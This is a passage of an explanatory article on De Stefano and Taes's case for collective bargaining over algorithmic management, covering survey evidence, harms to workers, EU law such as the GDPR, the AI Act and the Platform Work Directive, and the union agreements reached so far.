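# Valerio De Stefano and Simon Taes on Algorithmic Management and Collective Bargaining

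## Algorithmic management and the case for bargaining over it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, assign work to, monitor, evaluate, discipline and dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. The software may include artificial intelligence (AI), though much of it is simpler. Food-delivery couriers, for example, get their orders from an app and can lose access to the platform because of a poor rating. Warehouses, shops, restaurants and law firms also use parts of algorithmic management for ordinary employees.

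The labour lawyers Valerio De Stefano and Simon Taes argue that the best way to govern such software is for unions and employers to negotiate over it. De Stefano, an Italian scholar who once worked for the International Labour Organization, moved from KU Leuven in Belgium to Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto in 2022 and holds a research chair there. Taes was at KU Leuven's Institute for Labour Law when they wrote together. The European Trade Union Institute in Brussels published their paper *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining* in May 2021 as issue 10 of its *Foresight Brief*. Their article of the same title (De Stefano and Taes 2023) appeared online in December 2022 in *Transfer*, a European journal of labour research. According to its abstract, the article covers risks to non-discrimination, freedom of association and privacy, criticises EU legislative proposals for neglecting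 collective bargaining, and surveys what national unions in Europe were doing.

Collective bargaining is negotiation between unions and employers, or employers' associations, over pay and working conditions. The resulting written contract, called a collective agreement, may cover one company or a whole sector. EU documents call the two sides the social partners. Many European companies also have a works council, a body that workers elect to represent them and that is separate from any union. When an employer plans a change, the law may require information and consultation, which means the employer must tell workers' representatives about the plan and hear their views but can go ahead without their consent. Co-determination is a stronger right that requires the employer to get the representatives' agreement, or a ruling that takes its place, before acting.

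### How common the systems are

Estimates of how many firms use algorithmic management depend heavily on what is counted. In a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll the European Commission published in October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps (somewhat larger firms) said they used AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% planned to (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). The poll left out the largest employers. It also included uses that have little to do with managing staff, such as customer service, which was the most common use at 47%.

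The figure for monitoring performance and productivity was 36%, but the news reports differ on what it is a share of. EUbusiness gives it as a share of all the enterprises interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of the firms that already use the tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because only 42% of all firms use the tools at all, so 47% of all firms cannot be using them for customer service. Roughly 15% of the firms polled therefore use them to monitor performance and productivity.

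The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) got far higher figures by using a broader definition. It surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to tracking fatigue, and counted a firm as an adopter if the manager reported any one of them. By that measure, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in the United States use algorithmic management, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The definition includes software that only collects data on workers without processing it, and the OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth.

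The OECD's breakdown by type of tool is more useful than its totals. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software to sanction workers for poor performance.

Workers report less algorithmic management. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, interviewed more than 36,600 people in 35 countries for its 2024 survey. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) explains that the agency counted those who said a computer program did a given managerial task to a large or some extent. The agency's summary, *A new world of work*, describes algorithmic management as "still limited overall". Employees may not know what software their managers use. Even so, the safest reading is that scheduling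 and monitoring tools are common in European firms, while using software to punish workers is still a minority practice.

### From data to decision

De Stefano and Taes begin with data collection. Software that manages people requires a great deal of information about them, so almost anything a worker does becomes worth recording. A phone with GPS gives a courier's position and speed. Wearable devices log pace, movements and breaks, and "sociometric badges" also have a microphone that picks up a worker's tone of voice in conversations with colleagues. On a computer, monitoring programs can log keystrokes, applications and web history and take screenshots or webcam photographs. Some employers record working hours with fingerprints or face scans. Others hand out fitness bands or sleep trackers under wellness programmes, and may then gain access to the readings. The most unusual tools monitor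 emotional and mental state, such as the headbands that a Toronto start-up was marketing to employers, which read brain activity.

Much of this sounded futuristic in 2021, but the simpler kinds of tracking are now routine in at least one part of the labour market, remote work through online platforms. In a survey of these workers by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

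Software then draws inferences from the data. A supervisor has no time to read keystroke logs, so software condenses them into a report or a score, sometimes after adding what the worker has posted on social media. Some systems also aim to predict what a worker will do, such as apply for another job or have a child. De Stefano and Taes retell a case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil in which scores made for one purpose were used for another. In 2008 a company was selling a system that searched corporate email and messages for "idea generators", which would have missed anyone whose best ideas came up over lunch. When the recession hit, human-resources managers started their lay-offs with the people who had scored badly.

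The brief gives examples for every managerial function. In hiring, software scans applicants' faces during video interviews and rates how excited they seem about a task. In directing work, retailers use programs that set shifts by expected demand. One study of shops found that these programs left out the hidden costs of unstable schedules and so could give poor results even for the business. In evaluation, restaurant customers rate individual waiters through an app. Discipline is most automatic on platforms, where workers whose ratings fall below a set standard can lose access to jobs, which amounts to dismissal.

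Outside platform work, a human manager usually makes the final decision, but De Stefano and Taes doubt that this helps much. The manager sees a recommendation without knowing how the software arrived at it, particularly when the employer bought the program. With machine learning, even the programmer may not know. Managers also have reason to follow a system that their employer has paid a lot for. De Stefano makes this point more bluntly in *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, a speech he revised for publication in April 2026, where he says that very few managers will announce that they intend to ignore an expensive system's recommendation to fire someone.

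This account of office life is plausible, but neither text offers data for it. Surveys of employers give mixed evidence. In the Eurobarometer, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and 49% did not trust AI or automated systems in staff matters at all. Among the managers in the OECD survey, 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. Yet 27% of those using the tools said they could not follow the software's logic, and 28% said it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision. These figures do not include how often managers overrule the software, so the 90% could include companies where managers approve every recommendation.

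### The harms

De Stefano and Taes argue that developers can build their own biases into these systems, which vendors and employers often defend as a cure for the prejudices of individual bosses. They add that a mistake in the software spreads. For example, a low rating from a faulty face scan may stay on file and count against an applicant with every employer that uses the same program. In the OECD survey, American managers who work with such tools commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to think they had no effect or increased it overall.

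Rigid rules can discriminate even when nobody intends it, and De Stefano and Taes cite an Italian court ruling as an example. A food-delivery platform in Italy let couriers book time slots in advance, and its algorithm penalised those who missed a booked slot, whatever the reason. A courier with a medical emergency therefore incurred the same penalty as one who simply had not turned up. So did a courier on strike, although the Italian constitution protects collective action. The court ruled that the algorithm was discriminatory.

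That system made the simple error of ignoring why couriers missed shifts. Any courier could have told the designers that people miss shifts because they are ill or on strike, and requiring someone to ask for the reason before a penalty applied would have fixed much of the problem. The case is good evidence that workers know things about a system that its designers overlook, but it is weaker evidence for collective bargaining as such, because the remedy came from a judge applying discrimination law.

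The ruling is also the main evidence for De Stefano and Taes's claim that employers sometimes use these tools with "blatant anti-union aims". They give no separate example, and a penalty that hits strikers by accident is different from a plan to break a union. De Stefano has since warned that if software can predict that workers are about to organise, the employer can act on the prediction, and workers who suspect this may not organise in the first place.

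All of these problems are harder to correct because platforms seldom disclose how they gather and process ratings, and a worker cannot easily contest a score without knowing what went into it. The technology also leads to intrusion into private life because, unlike supervision by a person, sleep tracking and social media searches have no natural stopping point at the end of a shift.

The evidence on stress has improved since 2021. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, which draws on the 2024 survey, reports that employees subject to algorithmic management face higher demands and are more likely to experience job strain than other employees. Of the functions examined (monitoring performance, allocating tasks and scheduling), performance monitoring had the strongest association with poorer health. These are correlations, and high-pressure employers may also be the ones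 who buy monitoring software. Still, the findings fit poorly with the Eurobarometer, in which 75% of companies said they expect AI and algorithmic management to improve job quality.

### Why bargaining?

None of this yet shows that unions and employers should write the rules. The argument for that, put together from the brief and from De Stefano's restatement of 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers exercise managerial power over groups of workers, so the counterweight has to be collective as well.
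2. The harms go beyond privacy, so data protection law cannot deal with them alone.
3. Negotiators can fit a collective agreement to the circumstances of a sector or a company.
4. Limits agreed before an employer installs a system work better than repairs afterwards.
5. Therefore collective bargaining is the best instrument for governing algorithmic management.

The point about groups is easy to accept for schedules and work pace, because an employer sets these for a whole department and one worker's objection changes nothing. Individual consent also means little, since a worker can hardly refuse a person who has the power to give orders. De Stefano calls such consent "often little more than a fiction". But an employer dismisses people one at a time, and a worker who has lost a job because of a bad score needs a personal right to have somebody review the decision. De Stefano himself asks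 for a right to independent human review in an article with the labour lawyer Antonio Aloisi. A statute also binds employers towards all their workers at once, so the premise is a reason not to leave workers to protect themselves individually, but it doesn't settle whether unions or parliaments should protect them.

The best supported premise is that the harms go beyond privacy. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with every data protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The Eurofound findings on strain fit this well. But most countries have other relevant laws besides privacy law, such as those on discrimination and on health and safety at work, and the Italian couriers' case shows that such laws can apply to an algorithm.

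The claim that agreements can fit local conditions has some experimental support. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD in which workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another about a new technology. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. The experiment involved three German firms, the gains were the participants' own estimates, and Milanez calls for tests with more people, sectors and countries. It also tested consultation, which Aloisi and De Stefano consider too weak because workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have, in their view, no real influence. Managers at almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey say their firms already consult workers or their representatives, so if consultation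 were enough, there should be fewer grounds for complaint.

Flexibility also has drawbacks, because an agreement protects only the workers it covers and its quality depends on who negotiates it. Desmarais reports in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* that, according to Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation, many unions lack the expertise or capacity to take on the subject.

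De Stefano and Taes call early action "unquestionably more effective" than damage control. They compare no cases, but their reasoning is sound for harms that can be foreseen. Once an employer has paid for a system and managers rely on it, changing it is expensive, and scores already on file are hard to withdraw. Other harms, such as unforeseen kinds of stress, appear only once a system is in use, so bargaining would have to continue for as long as the employer uses it. Aloisi and De Stefano now want employers to assess risks before introducing a system and throughout its use, and to have a duty to suspend any system that does harm.

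The premises make a strong case that individual privacy rights are not enough and that workers should have a collective say early on. They do not fully support the conclusion that bargaining is best, which would require comparing it with legislation, inspection and litigation. De Stefano and Taes also shift in how they word this conclusion. In the brief, they describe bargaining as "arguably still the most effective tool" and say that agreements apply the general principles of legislation to particular workplaces, so that the two work together. In the abstract of the later article, they omit "arguably" and describe bargaining as "the most suitable regulatory instrument".

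De Stefano's restatement of 2026 contains a better argument, because it needs no such ranking. Software now helps to determine pay, shifts, working time, evaluation and discipline, and unions have always bargained over these. The employer still makes these decisions, through technology, so a union that gives up a subject because a program now handles it loses something it already had. He adds that, paradoxically, employers in many European countries must consult the works council or obtain an agreement before installing workplace cameras, yet often introduce far more intrusive digital tools without equivalent safeguards. He does not go through the countries one by one, and he cites Germany as a place where co-determination extends to AI-based monitoring, so the paradox holds in some legal systems more than in others. Where it does hold, extending the camera rule to the new tools would require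 no new principle.

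## How EU law helps or limits bargaining over algorithms

EU law affects what a collective agreement on algorithmic management may contain and how early workers' representatives learn of a new system. For self-employed workers, it also determines whether collective bargaining is legal. No EU law requires an employer to negotiate with a union over algorithmic management. The rules are spread across several laws with different scopes.

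### Collective agreements under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU. Article 88 lets member states make "more specific rules", by law or by collective agreement, for the use of employees' data in matters such as recruitment, the organisation of work and dismissal. These rules must include safeguards for workers' dignity and fundamental rights. In their ETUI brief, De Stefano and Taes cite Article 88 as proof that EU law already treats collective agreements as an important source of rules on workplace data.

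The wording left open whether an agreement could also loosen the GDPR's general rules. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered that question in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024). A German company was introducing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and copied employee data to its parent company's server in the United States. Its works council had agreed to a test phase on condition that nobody used Workday to appraise staff and that the company transferred only a short list of data, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers. The chairman of the works council sued, alleging that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status.

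German law allowed data processing on the basis of a collective agreement if the agreement contained the safeguards in Article 88 of the GDPR. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether the rest of the GDPR applied too, and whether judges should defer to the negotiators on which data were "necessary". The CJEU held that an agreement must also respect the GDPR's general principles, its list of lawful grounds for using data and its limits on sensitive data, such as health and union membership. Courts must review necessity in full and disregard any clause that does not comply. The judges accepted that negotiators are "generally well placed" to assess a workplace's needs, but would not allow compromises based on "economic or practical considerations" to undermine protection.

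A union therefore cannot accept unlawful monitoring in return for higher pay. This reduces the flexibility that De Stefano and Taes value in bargaining, but it protects workers whose negotiators were weak or badly informed. Agreements that are stricter than the GDPR are legally safer, because the court treats Article 88 as one of the clauses that allow additional or stricter rules. The court also gave negotiators, including works councils, the same discretion as a member state.

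In May 2025, according to a CJEU summary of national rulings, the Federal Labour Court found that transferring data beyond the list agreed with the works council was unnecessary, and that the resulting loss of control over the data counted as damage. But the ruling came about six years after the test phase ended, and it concerned one man's claim for compensation.

A more basic weakness for unions is that Article 88 permits agreements but gives no one a right to demand one. An employer who refuses to discuss a monitoring system does not breach the article.

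The GDPR does not define its general terms, such as fairness, proportionality and necessity, in detail. De Stefano therefore proposes interpreting them in light of the Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on work through apps and websites. The directive bans platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state, collecting data on private conversations or outside working hours, or predicting whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, for instance by joining a union or a strike. De Stefano argues that a practice that is disproportionate for a courier cannot be proportionate for an office worker under the same legal system.

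The argument is attractive, and the full review of necessity that the CJEU requires would give judges a chance to use it. But an employer could easily reply that lawmakers could have extended these bans to everyone and chose to limit them to platforms. De Stefano cites no court that has adopted his reading. He also warns that the law may move the other way. The Commission has proposed widening "legitimate interest", the ground on which a company may process data without consent when its interests are strong enough. De Stefano doubts assurances that this would leave workers' data unaffected.

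### Consultation and co-determination

A 2002 directive gives workers in the EU a general right to information and consultation. Each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, and must aim to reach an agreement. De Stefano and Taes complain that the best-known publications on the future of work ignore such procedures, which can start long before an employer decides on lay-offs. The right leaves the final decision to the employer, and it is easy to avoid because an employer can present new scheduling software as a routine update.

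German works councils have a stronger position because the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing or using a technical device designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. German courts read "designed to" broadly, so the rule applies to any device that can monitor workers, whatever the employer intends. This covers most software that logs what its users do. If the two sides cannot agree, either may go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's ruling then replaces the agreement.

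De Stefano credits an amendment for the German rule on AI-based monitoring, but the right dates from 1972 and covered ordinary software long before AI. What the reform of 2021 added was mostly support for using it:

- The employer must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI.
- The works council can call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense without first having to prove that it needs one.
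- The works council's right to approve guidelines for selecting staff, for example for hiring or dismissal, also applies when AI draws up the guidelines.

The paid expert may be the most useful of these, given how many unions lack the expertise to negotiate over software.

Co-determination has limits too. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data from those accounts and so could not use them for monitoring. Co-determination also requires a works council, and most German workplaces have none. It differs somewhat from what De Stefano and Taes recommend, because a works council may not call a strike and relies instead on a legal veto and the conciliation board. Germany is therefore good evidence that a collective right of consent can work in law, but weaker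 evidence for bargaining by unions.

The EU would find it hard to copy the German rule. Under its treaties, national governments must agree unanimously to EU legislation on co-determination. The treaties also exclude pay, the right of association and the right to strike from the EU's main powers over working conditions. This helps explain why many EU laws offer workers' representatives only information and consultation.

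### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, just as De Stefano and Taes were finishing their brief, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. Systems for recruiting, promoting, dismissing, monitoring or evaluating workers count as high-risk, as do some that allocate tasks. De Stefano and Taes approved of that classification and of the decision to cover self-employed and platform workers. They considered the rest far from sufficient. The adopted text meets some of their objections:

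| Objection in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Providers of workplace systems assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved | Unchanged |
| The text never mentions the social partners | Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system (Article 26(7)), but the Act adds no duty to consult or bargain |
| The Act could override stricter national law | Countries may keep or introduce laws that favour workers more, and may allow collective agreements that do so (Article 2(11)) |
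| The text assumes that any system that follows the procedures is acceptable | The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons; most other monitoring remains possible |
| The people who oversee a system need no special training or powers | Employers must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

The most serious of these fears was that the Act would limit how far national law could protect workers. An EU regulation applies directly and overrides conflicting national law, and several countries ban or severely limit technology for monitoring workers, often requiring employers to involve unions before installing it. De Stefano and Taes foresaw "an avalanche of deregulation" if the Act displaced such laws. Article 2(11) removes most of that danger by letting countries give workers stronger protection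 than the Act does when employers use AI. It does not cover rules on how companies develop and sell AI, so a country can forbid employers to use a certain kind of system but would have more trouble banning its sale.

The final text allows self-assessment, as feared. It even lets providers exempt a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it should not help sellers of software that scores workers.

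The AI Act only partly helps the social partners. De Stefano calls its right to information "weakly or vaguely formulated". Employers must inform workers before using a system, but they may already have bought it by then. In Germany this notice can alert a works council that already has a right to withhold consent, but in countries without such a right, workers' representatives may be unable to do anything about the system. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act also excludes software that does not meet its definition of AI. A fixed rule that deducts points for every missed shift could fall outside the Act, however much harm it does.

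Employers may not have to give this notice until December 2027. The high-risk duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone those for employment systems to December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, an employer who installs AI to rate staff at the end of 2026 would not have to notify their representatives under Article 26(7) for another year. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025 and is not affected.

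Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Omnibus also narrowed the Act's scope in May 2026 by removing machinery with AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules. Their example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. The change concerns accidents more than management, but it also shows that lawmakers can withdraw protections before they apply.

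### Platform workers and the self-employed

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the other laws but covers a much smaller group. Its data bans protect everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers also get information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account.

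The directive also supports collective action. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The representatives may use an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for contacting one another and their representatives. For couriers who share no workplace, this may matter as much as the consultation. The directive requires governments to encourage collective bargaining in platform work but does not compel any platform to bargain.

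The right to consultation covers only workers with an employment relationship. Self-employed couriers are still covered by the bans and the human review, but their representatives have rights only over personal data. The other half of the directive is therefore important, because it makes it easier to establish that a supposedly self-employed person is really an employee.

Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still calling on member states in *EU* (2026) to pass the necessary laws urgently. On the day of the deadline, the Commission asked them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", so at least some were evidently late. Delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A courier in a country without the new law cannot sue a platform on the directive alone, although national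 courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

Self-employed workers face another obstacle, because competition law treats each of them as a business. A union that negotiates minimum fees for freelancers can therefore look like a cartel, a group of businesses that agree on prices. In 1999, the CJEU exempted collective agreements for employees. In 2014, in a case about substitute musicians in Dutch orchestras, it ruled that the exemption also covered the "false self-employed", whose situation is comparable to that of employees, but not the genuinely self-employed.

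In September 2022 the Commission issued guidelines that widened the opening. They apply to people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. In the Commission's view, competition law does not apply to their collective agreements on working conditions if they belong to one of three groups:

1. those who earn at least half of their work income from a single client;
2. those who work side by side with employees doing similar tasks;
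3. those who work through digital labour platforms.

The Commission also said it would not act against some other agreements where the client is clearly stronger, for instance because it has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million.

The Commission's guidelines remove much of the legal risk for a self-employed courier who negotiates over ratings or the rules for closing accounts, but they do not give the courier a right to bargain. The guidelines bind the Commission, but courts and national competition authorities may take a different view, and a platform can decline to negotiate.

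### The planned Quality Jobs Act

An ordinary warehouse or office employee has none of the specific protections of the Platform Work Directive, and the AI Act does not help either if the employer's software is not AI. The Commission intends to fill at least part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act, which it had not published by 7 December 2026. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report of that date, gives 15 December as the planned publication date and reports that unions were asking the Commission to rework the act.

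The content of the Quality Jobs Act on algorithms is uncertain. In July the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) named algorithmic management and AI at work as the first of five priority areas. Pape (2026), in the European Parliament briefing *Towards a quality jobs act*, lists the others as health and safety, subcontracting, the transition to a greener and more digital economy, and enforcement together with the role of the social partners. Pape cautions that new measures may not follow in all five. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

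The European Trade Union Confederation's reply to the first consultation, ETUC (2026), calls for EU legislation on algorithmic management. When the second consultation opened, the confederation said in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, that the proposals were not ambitious enough and that non-legislative measures would not bring the urgent change workers need. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

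Unions also have older concerns that compete with algorithms for their attention. When 800 workers rallied outside the Commission on 1 December, the European federation of construction unions (EFBWW) issued a press release whose main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections.

Employers question the need for a new law. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, written for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, Lilliehöök argues that the EU already has extensive rules and that the main problem is poor implementation and enforcement. She wants the Commission to identify a gap that better enforcement cannot close before it proposes a new law. This test is reasonable, and the Commission could probably meet it for algorithmic management, because even perfect enforcement of the Platform Work Directive would not help a warehouse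 employee.

Her other demand, respect for national labour market models and the autonomy of the social partners, is more convincing here. In Sweden, unions and employers settle by agreement much of what other countries regulate by statute, and detailed EU rules could leave them less to negotiate. The new law could follow the model of the AI Act's Article 2(11) by setting minimum standards and leaving the rest to collective agreements.

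After publication, Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and countries need time to put it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took almost exactly five years to go from the Commission's proposal to the national deadline. At the same pace, employees outside platform work would wait until the end of 2031, and until then their unions have to negotiate with the rights they already have.

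## What unions had negotiated, and what later surveys found

When De Stefano and Taes recommended bargaining over algorithms in 2021, they had few results to point to. Their ETUI brief describes one, from Spain, and ends by putting seven questions to European unions:

1. Are employers in your country introducing algorithmic management, and how widely?
2. Do you know the risks, and are there any that the brief has missed?
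3. Does national law protect workers well enough, or does it need to change?
4. What difference can information and consultation rights make?
5. How could collective agreements protect workers better?
6. What part can unions play in regulating the software, and how can workers take part?
7. Do you know about the proposed AI Act, and do you plan to act on it?

These questions work better as discussion prompts than as a survey. None of them is about agreements that unions have signed, so even full answers would not show how common such agreements were.

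A conference followed on 24 March 2022. Its programme, *Collective bargaining and algorithmic management* (KU Leuven Institute for Labour Law, 2022), lists union speakers from Sweden, the UK, Poland, Italy, France and Spain, a researcher from Germany, and a representative of UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector unions. One question on the programme was what unions had been able to negotiate.

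The 2023 article drew on research in eight EU countries. In their abstract, De Stefano and Taes mention a map of national union initiatives but do not name the countries or say how many unions or agreements there were. The list of speakers does not identify the eight countries either, since the speakers came from only seven, including the UK, which had already left the EU. In *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues cite the article for its account of the risks and its case for bargaining, but repeat no figures from it. Their own study, and several others since, give a better idea of how much unions have negotiated.

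### The Spanish deal on algorithms

In March 2021 the Spanish government agreed on a law for delivery platforms with the country's two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, and the employers' organisations CEOE and CEPYME. The ETUI brief says the deal "could lead the way" and quotes a description of it by the legal scholar Ane Aranguiz. The law that Spain enacted, usually called the Riders' Law, differs from that description on every main point:

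| | The deal as the brief describes it | The law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Digital platforms | Companies in any sector |
| To whom | Trade unions | The works council |
| What | The algorithm | The parameters, rules and instructions on which it is based |
| Who benefits | Everyone who works through a platform | Employees, including delivery riders, whom the law presumes to be employees |

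The duty applies to algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job, including profiling. Brunnerová and colleagues also describe it as a duty on companies in general.

The mismatch probably comes from timing. Aranguiz wrote in March 2021, and the government did not publish the legal text until May, the month the brief appeared. The enacted version is better for ordinary employees, because works councils outside delivery, such as a bank's, can also use it. It is worse for self-employed people on platforms other than delivery apps, because they have no works council to receive the information. The law also gives works councils only a right to information. They cannot block a system, and the law does not say that the company must explain a system before switching it on.

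The deal is slightly odd evidence for collective bargaining. Unions and employers helped to write it, but it binds companies because it is a statute. It supports the brief's more modest claim, that law and bargaining work together, better than the later claim that bargaining is the most suitable instrument.

Later that year, after mediation, CCOO and UGT reached a collective agreement in the ordinary sense with the Spanish arm of the delivery company Just Eat. It provides for an "Algorithm Commission" and requires the company to inform the commission and each employee about the digital tools in use and any health risks they pose.

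### How many unions have an agreement

*Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022) reports a survey of workers carried out for UNI Europa in January and February 2022, just before the conference. About a third of the 1,395 respondents said their employer used algorithmic tools, a third said it did not, and a third did not know. Almost half said their union had raised concerns about monitoring software, but only 19% said it had brought algorithmic management into collective bargaining. Holubová found few agreements on the subject, and most of those that respondents described dealt only with personal data.

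Even these figures are probably too high for workers in general, because 94% of the respondents belonged to a union and about half of those members held a union post. Employers had done less than the unions. About 53% of respondents said their employer had never asked for workers' consent before using an algorithmic tool.

The most quoted numbers come from a survey by Brunnerová and colleagues, which received replies from 148 union representatives in 32 countries between May and September 2023. It found that 42% said their union was bargaining on AI-related themes, and 20% reported an agreement that dealt with AI. UNI Europa (2024) announced these as findings from all 148, but only 90 people answered the questions, so the percentages represent about 38 and 18 people. If the other 58 had neither to report, the shares would fall to roughly 26% and 12%. The survey also counted individuals, not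 unions, so a large union could appear more than once.

Some respondents used the word "bargaining" loosely. One ticked "We bargain on this topic" for tools that no company had yet wanted to introduce, because the union was ready to raise them. Kahancová (2024), one of the researchers, notes in the summary *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management* that the discussions behind the 42% may not be collective bargaining in the strict sense. The 20% figure is more useful as a rough estimate for unions interested enough to answer.

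Counts of the agreements themselves vary widely because the people counting look for different things:

- UNI Europa knew of 23 agreements across Europe with some mention of algorithmic management, Desmarais reported in October 2025.
- In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements (about 6%) regulated the introduction of new technology in 2023, according to official statistics in Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025). The number with clauses on AI may be lower.
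- In France, Eurofound reports, researchers found 242 company agreements that mentioned AI. The mentions took up 331 paragraphs in all, fewer than one and a half per agreement.

For many other countries, Eurofound's correspondents reported that collective agreements do not address AI directly.

In *Regulierung als Innovationsmotor*, a conference presentation in Vienna, Kahancová, Medas and colleagues (2026) report on a second round of the UNI Europa survey in 2025. The share of unions already bargaining over AI had clearly grown, and unions still raised the subject much more often than employers did. The survey alone is weak evidence of growth. The two rounds together drew 195 responses, which leaves only about 47 for 2025 if the first round accounts for its full 148, and unions with something to report may also have been more willing to reply. But the researchers also collected 108 new agreements,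 compared with 31 in the first round, and a change in who answered the survey cannot explain that increase.

### What the agreements cover

Brunnerová and colleagues read the 31 agreements from the first round, excluded one and coded the rest by topic. An agreement could cover several topics.

| Topic | Agreements (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Training on new AI tools | 22 |
| Involving employees or unions when new technology arrives | 18 |
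| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Compliance with data protection law | 12 |
| Involving employees or unions in data protection | 11 |
| Tools for monitoring and surveillance | 3 |
| Use of AI in hiring, organising work or assessing workers | 1 |

The bottom two rows matter most for the brief's argument because they concern management itself. De Stefano and Taes hope that agreements will set specific limits on surveillance and ban the most intrusive tools, but very few of the 30 agreements deal with such tools. Most help workers adapt to the technology or promise them a say in it.

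Unions would like to bargain over more issues than they do now. In the same survey, 13% of respondents already bargained over a right to challenge automated decisions, and another 68% wanted to. Only 8% bargained over the automated screening of CVs.

The 30 agreements are not a representative sample. Half come from Spain, eight come from Germany, and none come from Denmark, although Holubová had already described a detailed Danish agreement. That agreement gives savings bank employees a say in how new systems are introduced into their work and requires management to state a system's purpose and likely consequences in writing.

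A count of clauses that mention AI can also miss older rules that apply to it. Eurofound gives the example of a Belgian collective agreement from 1983. Under the agreement, an employer that decides to invest in technology with significant consequences for the workforce must explain the plan in writing and consult employees' representatives. This wording covers scheduling algorithms, although it was not written with them in mind.

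The count can also overstate bargaining on AI. Ireland's public service agreement for 2024–2026 mentions AI, but mainly to commit the unions to cooperating with new technology and "maximising the benefits" of it. A database that counts mentions would record this as bargaining on AI, even though the passage doesn't restrict what managers may do.

A few agreements do cover the software's decisions. In Britain in 2019, the GMB union got the parcel company Hermes to change its automated payment system so that couriers received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them afterwards. The deal also gave workers a way to contest decisions made by technology.

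The Danish union 3F went further in a 2024 agreement with the cleaning platform Hilfr. According to Eurofound, all the cleaners became employees, and the company accepted full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions. It must explain and justify those decisions, and cleaners can challenge them through the system that settles other Danish labour disputes. Such cases show that algorithms are not too technical to bargain over, but they remain exceptions, and each union was dealing with a single company.

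### Why results differ between countries

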